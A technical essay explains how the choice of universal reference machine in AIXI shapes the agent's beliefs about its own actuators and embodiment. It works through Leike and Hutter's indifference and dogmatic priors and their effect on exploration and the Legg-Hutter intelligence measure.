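# How the choice of universal machine shapes an idealized agent's beliefs about its own embodiment

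## The agent, the reference machine and what counts as a belief about embodiment

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker with unlimited memory and computing time. It starts with no experience and gives some credence to every environment that a computer program could describe. It updates those credences as data arrive and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, and researchers use it mainly as a theoretical standard for agents that engineers can build.

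AIXI initially gives more credence to environments with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language. Specifying what AIXI believes therefore requires choosing a reference machine, the computer for which program lengths are measured. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI behave about as badly as any agent can. The choice also affects AIXI's beliefs about its own embodiment: what its inputs and outputs connect to, where in the world it sits, what its actions do, and whether anything can damage it.

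### Actions, percepts and value

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and its environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of past actions and percepts, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, and its observations are data from its cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

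An environment ν (nu) is a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts, possibly with some randomness. The expression ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) stands for the probability that the percepts e₁…eₜ follow if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. A percept may not depend on later actions. Some program must also be able to approximate these probabilities from below, ever more closely, though without any guarantee of how close it has come. The environment assigns probabilities to the percepts before the double bar, but not to the actions after it, which it only receives as input.

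The agent cares about future reward, and a discount function says how much each step counts. With weights γₖ for the steps, and Γₜ for the sum of all weights from step t onwards, the value of a policy in an environment is

V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

where E is the expected value given the history so far. Division by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. A common choice is geometric discounting, in which every step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.99, the next 459 steps carry all but one per cent of the weight.

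### The universal mixture

If the agent knew the true environment, it could follow the policy with the highest value there. AIXI does not know it, so it uses an average over all candidate environments. Building this average requires a universal machine, a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translation program. There are infinitely many such machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that choosing one amounts to choosing how to encode programs as strings of bits.

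Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment ν on the chosen machine. The universal mixture, written ξ (xi), is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where the sum runs over all environments. The weights w are the universal prior. Each additional bit of length halves the weight, but no environment in the class ever gets zero. The weights add up to at most one because no valid program is the beginning of another, a condition under which the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs cannot exceed one (Kraft's inequality).

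There is a second way to arrive at ξ. Feed the machine the agent's actions on one tape and the results of coin flips on another, as its program. The chance that the coin flips spell out a particular program p of length |p| is 2^(−|p|), and so

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with e₁…eₜ when they read a₁…aₜ.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe this as piping random noise through the machine. Every program in the coin-flip version is deterministic. The weighted sum also covers stochastic environments, but a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce any of those. Leike and Hutter note that the two definitions agree up to constant factors, though they are not necessarily equal. In the weighted sum, a hypothesis is a rule from actions to percepts, no matter how many programs compute it, whereas in the coin-flip version each program is a separate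 hypothesis, with whatever internal structure it has.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the same prior, and presents that prior as mathematically motivated and "not an arbitrary choice". That description may well fit the preference for short programs, but this preference does not determine which universal machine to use.

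### Programs that fall silent

Some programs stop producing output but never halt. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the class of environments has to include them. The probabilities of the possible percepts at a step may therefore add up to less than one. For example, an environment might assign a probability of 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, leaving 0.1 for the case where no percept arrives. Such a probability assignment is called a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is the measure loss at that step.

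Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a critical account of AIXI's prediction-only counterpart, explains why theorists accept this complication. No program can list all computable probability measures, and a mixture over all of them is not computable. A program can, however, list the wider class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and this class contains its own mixtures. Sterkenburg therefore regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity. He asks why someone who wants to model the end of the data would not encode that event in the data.

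Leike and Hutter mention two readings of the missing probability, that the environment ends or that the agent dies, and add that their proofs depend on neither. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adopt the second reading and treat the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows the designer to assign a utility to histories that terminate. In the value function above, missing probability contributes nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as receiving zero reward from then on.

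One can also remove the gap. Solomonoff normalization, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction, divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the total over all possible next symbols. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the rule for a semimeasure ν over strings as

ν_norm(xa) = ν_norm(x) · ν(xa) / Σ ν(xb), summed over all symbols b.

In the example, normalization changes 0.6 and 0.3 to two thirds and one third. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) observes that the normalized predictor performs just as well as the original, because normalization never lowers the probability of a string. But normalization does affect the agent's beliefs about its embodiment, because it makes the agent certain that another percept will follow whatever it does.

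### Why the machine looks harmless

The invariance theorem is the usual reason given for not worrying about the choice of reference machine. A universal machine U can run the programs of any other machine T unchanged if they are preceded by a header that identifies T. In the proof in Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), U finds T by its index in a list of all machines. An index of n bits needs a header of 2n + 1 bits, because the header must also mark where the index ends. If T produces a string from some program, U can therefore produce it from a program at most 2n + 1 bits longer. This extra length, called the compiler constant, depends on the two machines but not on the string.

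If both machines are universal, the argument works in both directions, and the probabilities their mixtures assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that specialists therefore call the choice of machine largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

The constants have only a mild effect on prediction. Suppose the mixture predicts an infinite sequence generated by some program, and define its error at each step as one minus the probability it gave the correct symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter show that these errors sum to at most K · ln 2, or about 0.69K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Switching to a machine with a compiler constant of 100 bits therefore raises this limit by at most about 69. They conclude that the choice of machine matters only for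 short sequences. They also assume that natural machines have short translation programs for one another, which excludes a computer with a long arbitrary string built into its hardware. They concede, however, that there is no agreed machine from which to measure "short".

Sterkenburg is more sceptical, objecting that the importance of the constants depends on whether one fixes the machines or the sequence first. If the two machines are fixed first, the constants matter less as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, one can pick machines that make the ratio between the two probabilities anything. Even for two fixed machines, there are some sequences on which the predictions never converge. An agent that has just begun to act has a short sequence, so the exception that Rathmanner and Hutter allow covers the period in which AIXI must first decide what its actuators are for.

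The reassurance is even weaker for an agent that acts. A predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts, but AIXI's beliefs influence its actions, which influence what it sees. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem for AIXI is possible.

### How far a change of machine can move the odds

Compiler constants do give a limit on how far two machines can disagree about any pair of hypotheses. Suppose that machine V can run U's programs at a cost of a bits, and that U can run V's at a cost of b bits. For any hypothesis h,

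K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + a and K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + b.

Moving from U to V therefore lengthens the shortest program for h by at most a bits or shortens it by at most b. For two hypotheses, the gap between the lengths of their shortest programs shifts by at most a + b bits, which happens when one program grows by a bits and the other shrinks by b. Since the odds are 2 to the power of the gap, they change by at most a factor of 2^(a+b).

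Ten bits of length correspond to odds of 1,024 to 1, and 20 bits to about a million to 1. If the two translation lengths add up to 100 bits, which is a very short program by ordinary standards, the limit is a factor of roughly 10³⁰. The same limit applies to the coin-flip version. Each of U's programs reappears on V with an *a*-bit prefix, so the total weight of a group of programs falls by at most a factor of 2^a, provided the translation preserves the feature that defines the group.

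Evidence does not reduce this factor. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. That ratio is the same on every machine, so two AIXIs with different reference machines and the same history always disagree about the odds by the same factor. Data can outweigh this disagreement but not remove it. Suppose one hypothesis gives every percept that arrives a probability of one, and the other gives each a probability of one half. Every step then doubles the odds in favour of the first, and after ten steps, initial odds of 1,024 to 1 against it have become even. If the two hypotheses give the same probabilities to every percept that arrives, the odds never change.

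The discussion so far assumes an agent that computes the mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that only approximate it, as a trained neural network might, with a gap of η in the training objective. When such a predictor is tested under a second prior that gives no hypothesis more than C times its weight in training, its average error is of the order of log C + Cη. If the second prior comes from a different reference machine, C can be as large as 2^(a+b), where a and b are the compiler lengths. The first term then grows linearly with a + b but the second grows exponentially, so the choice of machine can matter much more for approximate predictors than for exact ones.

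### The mixing lemma

How much can one achieve within the limit? Leike and Hutter answer this with a lemma that underlies most of their constructions. Let ξ be a universal mixture whose weights w a program can approximate from below, let ρ (rho) be any environment in the class, and let q and q′ be fractions with q above zero, q′ at least zero, and q + q′ at most one. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture.

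To prove this, we multiply the weight of every environment by q and then add q′ to the weight of ρ. The new weights are all positive because q is positive, and they sum to at most q + q′, which is at most one. A program that approximates the old weights from below can do the same for the new ones. Averaging all environments with the new weights gives exactly qξ + q′ρ.

A universal prior can therefore give any environment in the class almost any initial probability short of one. In one example, Leike and Hutter assign 0.999 to a favoured environment and leave 0.001 for everything else. This still satisfies the requirement that every hypothesis get some weight, so the requirement constrains the prior very little.

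A machine that does this is easy to construct. Let V read its program bit by bit. If the first ten bits are all zeros, V runs the rest as a program for U. Otherwise, V uses the bits that follow as the source of randomness for ρ. V is universal because it can run any program for U with ten extra bits. But only one random program in 1,024 runs on U, so ρ starts with a probability above 0.999. Suppose that the shortest program for ρ on U has 300 bits. Switching from U to V then raises the odds of ρ against any other environment by a factor of about 2^310. This is close to the most that the odds bound permits, because U needs about 300 bits to describe V. If ρ is a simple environment, of 20 bits say, both translation programs stay short and ρ is still nearly certain, so requiring short translation programs excludes only complicated prejudices.

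Averaging over machines does not help by itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) places a second prior over the machines and finds that, as long as this prior covers all universal machines, the class of resulting priors does not change and so still includes the bad ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act optimally.

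### What AIXI learns from its own actions

One result, called on-path convergence, holds on every universal machine. When an agent follows any policy π in any true environment μ (mu) in the class, the value that the mixture ξ assigns to π converges, with probability one, to π's true value in μ. Leike derives this from the mixture's positive weight on μ. Because of that weight, any event with positive probability in μ also has positive probability in ξ, and under this condition the predictions of ξ and μ merge. Applied to AIXI's own policy, the theorem means that AIXI comes to predict the results of the actions it actually takes.

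No comparable result holds for actions that AIXI never takes. Leike stresses that AIXI's estimate of an untried policy's value may stay far too low forever, because the low estimate keeps AIXI from trying it.

A small example shows how the choice of machine matters. A robot has two commands. The first earns a reward of 0.5 each time. The second drives a motor and earns 1 each time in environment A, but in environment B it is connected to nothing and earns 0. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only candidate environments, and that rewards at each step count for 0.99 as much as those at the step before. Trying the second command once loses 0.5 if B is true. If A is true, the robot gains 0.5 at that step and every later one, for a discounted total of 50. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the odds against A are shorter than 100 to 1.

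On a machine where the programs for A and B are equally long, the robot tries the second command immediately and learns one step later whether A or B is true. On a machine where A's program is ten bits longer, the odds against A are 1,024 to 1, and the robot stays with the first command. A and B predict the same results from that command, so the odds never change and the robot never tries the second. Its predictions are always correct, but the ten-bit difference permanently determines its belief about its own motor, and it receives only half the reward it could have had.

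### World, read-out and write-in

An environment in this formalism only turns actions into percepts, so finding a belief about embodiment requires looking inside the program. Leike defines a standard type of environment, the partially observable Markov decision process, whose structure suggests where to look. It has a set of hidden states with a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines the percept from the state.

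A program of this form has three parts. The *world* is the set of states and the laws by which they change. The *read-out* computes the agent's percepts from the state of the world. The *write-in* changes the world according to the agent's action. For the robot, the world could be a simulated building, the read-out a routine that extracts the image at one camera, and the write-in a routine that applies a voltage to one motor.

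The terms needed to discuss embodiment follow from these parts:

- The *interface* is the read-out and the write-in together, the link between the agent's channels and particular parts of the world.
- *Self-location* is the part of the hypothesis that fixes where in the world the data come from. If a simulated world contains about a billion equally suitable cameras, it takes some 30 bits to single out an arbitrary one.
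- The *actuator link* is the content of the write-in, how the agent's actions change what happens. "This command turns the left wheel" and "this command turns the right wheel" are different actuator links in the same world.

A belief about embodiment is then a comparison of weights. In this sense, AIXI believes that its data come from the camera in the hall if programs with that read-out carry most of the weight left after its history so far. If two interfaces predict different percepts for the actions AIXI takes, the data will eventually outweigh the initial odds set by the reference machine. Those odds don't change if the interfaces differ only about actions AIXI never takes, as in the motor example.

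Two programs may also describe different worlds yet make all the same predictions. For example, one program could simulate a building, and another could simulate its mirror image with a read-out and write-in that reverse left and right. Both give the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions, so they are a single environment in the weighted sum, and AIXI acts the same way whichever of them has more weight. The odds between them depend only on their lengths on the reference machine.

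The split itself is partly a matter of interpretation. Leike observes that any environment fits the definition if we treat the histories themselves as its states. The "world" is then only a log of what the agent has done and received, and it contains no body. No data can refute this description. When a program does contain a building with a robot in it, that is because including them was a short way to produce the percepts.

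None of these parts contains the agent. AIXI has no separate symbol for itself and no hypotheses about its own policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because it treats its policy as fixed and assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is computing the player. Leike considers this picture accurate for programs that play chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, whose environment contains and computes them. A hypothesis can still describe a robot down to the circuits that run its control software, but AIXI treats those circuits like any other object in the world, and they matter to its decisions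 only through the read-out and the write-in. A program with no write-in, whose percepts arrive regardless of what the agent does, is still a legitimate environment, and its starting weight depends on the machine.

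## A machine under which actions appear to have no effect

The robot in the motor example stayed wrong about its second command because it never tried that command. Leike and Hutter also constructed a universal machine on which AIXI can try every command many times and still never connect any of them with its results. They call the prior this machine produces the indifference prior, because under it AIXI rates all policies equally good. The construction assumes an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning the discount function gives no weight to rewards after step m.

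### How the machine scrambles the actions

Suppose that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. The altered machine U′ reads m bits s₁…sₘ from its program tape and then runs the rest of the tape as a program p for U. But p does not receive the agent's actions directly. U′ first combines each action with the scrambling bit for that step by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which leaves the action unchanged if the bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1:

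U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁⊕s₁)…(aₜ⊕sₜ))

After step m the scrambling bits run out, and actions pass through unchanged. U′ is still universal, since it can run any program for U once m zeros are added to the front.

The proof uses the coin-flip version of the mixture. Write e for the percepts of the first m steps, a for the actions and s for the scrambling bits. By definition,

ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σ 2^(−|q|), over the programs q for which U′(q, a) begins with e.

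Every such program consists of m scrambling bits followed by some p, so its length is m + |p| and the sum splits into two:

ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σₛ Σₚ 2^(−m−|p|), over the p for which U′(sp, a) begins with e.

The definition of U′ lets us replace U′ by U:

ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σₛ Σₚ 2^(−m−|p|), over the p for which U(p, a⊕s) begins with e.

Now hold a fixed and let s run through all 2^m strings. Then a⊕s also runs through all 2^m strings, each exactly once. If the actions are 10, for example, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 10, 11, 00 and 01. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so we can write s in place of a⊕s:

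ξ′(e ‖ a) = Σₛ Σₚ 2^(−m−|p|), over the p for which U(p, s) begins with e.

The actions no longer appear on the right-hand side, so the predicted percepts do not depend on them. For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter number the actions and replace exclusive-or with addition modulo the number of actions.

The last line is also the average of ξ(e ‖ s) over all possible action sequences s. AIXI on U′ therefore expects whatever AIXI on U would expect if fair coin flips chose its actions. Every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal. AIXI's actions then depend entirely on how it breaks ties, which its definition leaves open. If it breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, it will take that action m times in a row.

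### A lifetime of two steps

Suppose m = 2 and a program p gives a reward of 1 whenever it receives action 1 and 0 otherwise. On U′, p has four equally weighted versions, one for each pair of scrambling bits. The table shows the two rewards that each version gives for each pair of actions.

| Scrambling bits | Actions 0, 0 | Actions 0, 1 | Actions 1, 0 | Actions 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
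| 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each column contains the same four pairs of rewards, so the expected total is 1 whatever the agent does. Yet the actuator link works in every row, so the action always determines the reward, and only the direction of the link differs. AIXI is indifferent because it averages over links with opposite directions. An environment that ignored the actions and set each reward by coin flip would give exactly the same predictions.

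Suppose that AIXI takes action 1 first and receives 1. This rules out the two lower rows, so the first scrambling bit was 0. At the second step, action 1 yields 1 in one of the remaining rows and 0 in the other, so the odds are even, as they were for the first step. AIXI has learned how its actuator was wired at the first step, but the wiring at the second depends on a fresh bit.

With a longer lifetime and the full set of programs, AIXI does learn patterns in its rewards, but it doesn't learn that its actions affect them. Suppose it alternates between the two actions and the rewards alternate with them. A program whose rewards alternate regardless of the actions fits this history under every setting of the scrambling bits, whereas the program that rewards action 1 fits it under only one setting of the bits used so far. AIXI may therefore predict that the rewards will keep alternating whichever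 action it takes next. If it breaks the pattern and the reward changes too, it revises its theory of the rewards but still treats them as independent of its actions. No evidence within the first m steps would correct this, not even a camera image of the robot's wiring diagram, because the proof covers every possible sequence of percepts. On-path convergence doesn't prevent the error, because it is a result about the limit and the agent's lifetime ends at step m.

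### One scrambling bit for the whole lifetime

A small change to the machine makes the wiring learnable. In this variant, which is an illustration and not Leike and Hutter's construction, the machine V reads a single bit b and applies it at every step. If b is 0, V passes actions through unchanged, and if b is 1, V flips them.

With the same program p, AIXI on V starts out just as ignorant of b, so each action has an expected reward of one half at the first step. But the first reward now reveals b, and AIXI can collect a reward of 1 at every later step. Over 100 steps it expects a total of 99.5, compared with 50 on U′. Running U's programs on V takes only one extra bit, and the construction works for any lifetime.

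An agent can thus correct a wrong or missing belief about an actuator if the wiring at one step is related to the wiring at later steps, and if the agent takes an action whose result depends on that wiring. U′ violates the first condition, and the robot that never ran its motor violated the second. In an intermediate case, a machine would read 20 scrambling bits and repeat them in a cycle. The agent in this example could not predict the wiring during the first 20 steps, but would then know the whole cycle.

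Even on V, the agent can learn only which command earns the reward. As with the building and its mirror image, the agent cannot distinguish direct wiring in a world that rewards action 1 from reversed wiring in a world that rewards action 0.

Sterkenburg reports a theorem that, for pure prediction, choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of a universal mixture. One can describe U′ in the same way. It spreads each environment's weight on U evenly over the 2^m ways of rewiring the first m actions. On U itself, direct wiring needs no extra code, while an irregular pattern of flips over m steps typically needs about m extra bits. U therefore gives much more weight to regular wirings, which allows AIXI to use a past result to predict the next one. U′ removes this preference, so an agent that starts with its prior cannot learn what its actuators do, even though treating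 all wirings alike might look like a fair expression of ignorance about them.

### What complete indifference costs

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the translation lengths between the two machines. Running a U′ program on U takes at most K(U) + K(m) extra bits, plus a constant, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself and K(m) is the length of the shortest program for the number m. Running a U program on U′ takes at most m extra bits, which are the zeros that switch off the scrambling. U′ has no programs of m bits or fewer.

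These two lengths can be very different. A robot that sends one binary command per second for a day has a lifetime of 86,400 steps. This number has 17 binary digits, so U can specify it in about 35 bits with the marking scheme described earlier. But U′ needs 86,400 extra bits to run an ordinary program. A rule that admitted any machine with a short description on U would therefore admit U′, unless it also required short translation in the other direction.

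No construction can avoid the second drawback. Suppose an environment repeats each action back to the agent as its next observation, and its shortest program on some machine has n bits. For every sequence of m actions, the mixture must then give the matching sequence of observations a probability of at least 2^(−n). If the mixture's predictions don't depend on the actions, the probabilities of these 2^m observation sequences sum to at most one, so 2^m · 2^(−n) is at most one and n is at least m. On an ordinary machine the echo program might take 20 bits. A machine that can run ordinary programs by adding c bits to them can therefore keep AIXI completely indifferent for at most c + 20 steps.

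The scrambling has to stop eventually. If a machine drew a fresh scrambling bit at every step forever, switching the scrambling off would take infinitely many zeros, but universality, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* defines it, allows only a finite prefix. The lifetime m must therefore be finite and known when the machine is built. Leike and Hutter note that the theorem fails if one lengthens the agent's life without changing U′. The first m actions still make no difference to AIXI's predictions, but later ones do, so some policies are better than others. The difference may matter little in practice. With the 0.99 discounting used earlier, 459 scrambling bits cover all but one per cent of the weight, so AIXI's values for any two policies differ by at most 0.01.

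A prior that is only nearly certain that actions have no effect does no harm. If we use the mixing lemma to favour an environment that ignores the actions, that environment adds the same amount to the value of every policy. The ranking of policies then depends only on the ordinary mixture, so AIXI acts exactly as it would on the ordinary machine. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, a LessWrong forum post that defends AIXI as a research model, predicts that such "nihilistic" considerations will cancel out. They do as long as some weight remains on hypotheses in which actions matter and the mixture as a whole still favours some actions over others. The indifference prior also gives weight to those hypotheses, but their effects cancel one another, so the mixture favours no action.

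### The objection that nobody would choose this machine

Leike and Hutter call U′ unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* describes the machines in their paper as "aggressively bad" choices and finds it unsurprising that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the same paper, one commenter suspects that the problem would arise only in a language designed to cause it. The reply is that this instinct is shared but is "not a proof".

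The echo argument supplies much of the missing proof for complete indifference. An accidental choice of machine could produce complete indifference over a long lifetime only if the machine made every ordinary program longer by nearly as many bits as there are steps in that lifetime. How reassuring this is depends on the length of the lifetime. For the robot's day, the increase would be nearly 86,400 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, which is small for a piece of software.

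The objection also needs a reason to prefer the natural machine, and nobody has yet stated one precisely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes this point about prediction. A string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. Without a principled reason to reject the gruesome machine, Solomonoff prediction gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. The same problem arises for actuators, because some universal machine has a very short program in which a command turns the left wheel for the first thousand steps and the right wheel after that.

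Leike and Hutter point out that passive prediction has a parallel weakness. Leike calculates that the number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the length of the shortest program in bits, so if that program is longer than m bits, the limit allows an error at every one of the first m steps. Applying the m scrambling bits to the output instead of the actions produces a counterpart of U′ for prediction. This machine gives every sequence of m symbols the same probability, so the predictor does no better than chance until the bits run out. The indifference prior therefore causes a failure to learn from limited data, which can also affect a mere predictor, whereas the prior in the next section deters the agent from exploring.

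For prediction, Rathmanner and Hutter propose to reduce the problem by putting existing knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is no longer short. *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* similarly proposes that designers correct AIXI's misconceptions by supplying a suitable history of actions and percepts. This would work for the robot with the untried motor, and one recorded step would be enough on V. On U′ it works only if the record is longer than m steps, because the first m steps use up the scrambling bits and contain no information about what the commands do. The designers would thus have to know m, or something close to it, to know when to stop. A participant in the LessWrong discussion raises the same difficulty about forced exploration in general, asking how anyone would know that the agent had explored enough.

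## A machine that makes the agent expect ruin if it departs from a fixed policy

Leike and Hutter also constructed a machine that gives AIXI an overwhelming reason to follow one particular policy, whereas the scrambling machine gives it no reason to prefer any action to another. The machine's designer can choose any computable policy. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the dogmatic prior, because the agent conforms to an arbitrary "ideology" for fear of permanently losing reward. This prior works for an agent with an unlimited lifetime, and it takes far fewer bits than making the agent completely indifferent.

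### A threat that no observation can refute

Let π be the chosen policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. We define an environment ν as follows. As long as all the agent's actions agree with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. At the first action that departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0, and it pays 0 at every step after that, always with the same blank observation. Leike and Hutter call this condition hell. A program can compute π and approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to the class of environments. By the mixing lemma,

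ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is then a universal mixture for any small positive fraction ε.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far, with history h. Since ν and ξ gave h the same probability, Bayes' rule puts the weight of ν after h at

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = ½ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε).

The probability of the history cancels out, so with ε = 0.01, the weight of ν is about 0.99 at the first step and remains so after a million steps.

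If the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the expected value is the same as under ξ alone. If it departs, ν contributes nothing, and the other part contributes at most its own weight, ε/(1+ε), because no value exceeds 1. This weight is less than ε, so following π is the only optimal action whenever its expected value under ξ is more than ε. The agent therefore departs only when it expects almost no reward from π.

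A later version of the proof, in Leike's thesis, shows more clearly why the belief is so stable. Leike gives every environment a twin that behaves identically under π but gives no reward after the agent departs from π, and moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. While the agent follows π, each observation changes the weights of an environment and its twin by the same factor. The agent can therefore learn about its surroundings in great detail while remaining just as convinced that departing from π would end its rewards.

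Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. For example, the machine could read seven bits and remove the threat only if all of them are zero, so that one random program in 128 runs without it. In the other direction, Leike and Hutter put the number of extra bits at K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) plus a constant, which is small if π is simple. The indifference prior needed 86,400 extra bits for the robot with a lifetime of one day. A rule that admits only machines with short translation programs in both directions would therefore exclude the indifference machine but admit the dogmatic one.

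### A left arm that never moves

Suppose a robot has two arms, and π does all its work with the right one. On the dogmatic machine, the robot never moves its left arm. It also can't improve its work with the right arm, because π prescribes every action. A small variation on the theorem allows it to improve. Let ν copy ξ until the agent first sends a command to the left arm, and give zero reward from then on. Any policy that never uses the left arm now has the same value as on the ordinary machine. As long as the best of these policies is worth more than ε, the agent judges every command to the left arm to be a mistake. The robot may become very skilled with its right arm, and an observer might notice nothing odd except that the left arm never moves.

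The expectation of ruin is a belief about an actuator link. The hypotheses with and without the threat can be identical for the building, the camera and the right arm, and differ only in what the write-in does with a command to the left arm. On-path convergence corrects the robot's beliefs only about the right arm, because the robot never sends the left arm a command and so never receives a percept that follows one.

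The robot can't rule out ν from indirect evidence, such as seeing that the arm is intact, reading the maker's manual or watching a technician lift the arm by hand. These percepts have the same probability under ν as under ξ, because the two differ only after the robot's own command. A single command would be enough to test ν, since any reward above zero would refute it.

Making the robot more patient doesn't help either, although it did in the earlier motor example, because a failed trial here loses all future reward instead of a single reward. Suppose the right arm earns 0.5 per step. Even if the left arm might earn 1 per step forever, trying it is worth at most the probability that the threat is false. A threat with probability just over one half is therefore enough to deter the robot, and making it that probable takes roughly one bit. The seven-bit version is much stronger than necessary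 here and would deter the robot even if the right arm earned only 0.02 per step.

### Every policy is optimal on some machine

The theorem implies that AIXI can imitate any computable policy. For any margin, however small, Leike and Hutter find a universal mixture under which AIXI's value stays within that margin of π's value in every environment, even those that no program can compute. Their proof relies on discounting. With the 0.99 discounting used earlier, only the first 459 steps matter much, and there are only finitely many histories of that length. The ordinary mixture assigns π a positive value after each of them, so one can choose ε below the smallest of these values. AIXI then follows π for all 459 steps, whatever happens. Seven bits would probably not be enough for this, because the expected value of π may be tiny after hundreds of steps without reward, and ε has to be smaller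 still.

An agent with a finite lifetime follows π to the end. In that case π need not be computable, because a finite table can list its actions. With dogmatic priors, each policy has its own mixture under which it is the only optimal policy, whereas on the indifference machine a single mixture makes all policies optimal.

These results also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter suggested scoring an agent by its performance across all computable environments, with the universal prior as weights:

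Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of the policy π in the environment ν before the agent has any experience. The score lies between 0 and 1, and by definition AIXI has the highest score if the agent and the measure use the same machine.

With some choices of machine, AIXI can score almost as badly as possible. To prove this, Leike and Hutter first find a computable policy with nearly the lowest score, which exists because the first few hundred actions determine almost the whole score and a program can store those actions in a table. They then give AIXI a dogmatic prior for this policy. Altering the measure instead of AIXI can also produce a low score. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores less than 0.001,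 and every agent that starts differently scores more than 0.999.

Any computable policy can also come close to the highest possible intelligence score. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing, so there is a universal machine on which a robot that never powers a motor is nearly the most intelligent agent possible. On a dogmatic machine, this is partly because the highest possible score falls to about the score for doing nothing under the ordinary mixture. But the mixing lemma can also produce a high score in absolute terms. If an environment gives a reward of 1 until the agent acts and 0 from then on, and the machine gives that environment a weight of 0.999, the robot scores above 0.999.

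*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, claims only that AIXI is optimal relative to its prior. It describes the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward as solved "implicitly", since AIXI explores whenever it expects the knowledge to increase its reward. That is accurate, but on a dogmatic machine AIXI never tries the left arm. The report lists the choice of machine among the theory's shortcomings, and although it repeats the usual invariance argument, it allows that the choice may matter in practice. For the robot, a compiler constant of seven bits can determine which arm it ever uses. The report suggests gathering as much data as possible and training an approximate predictor on them, but more data would help the robot only if they included commands to the left arm and their results.

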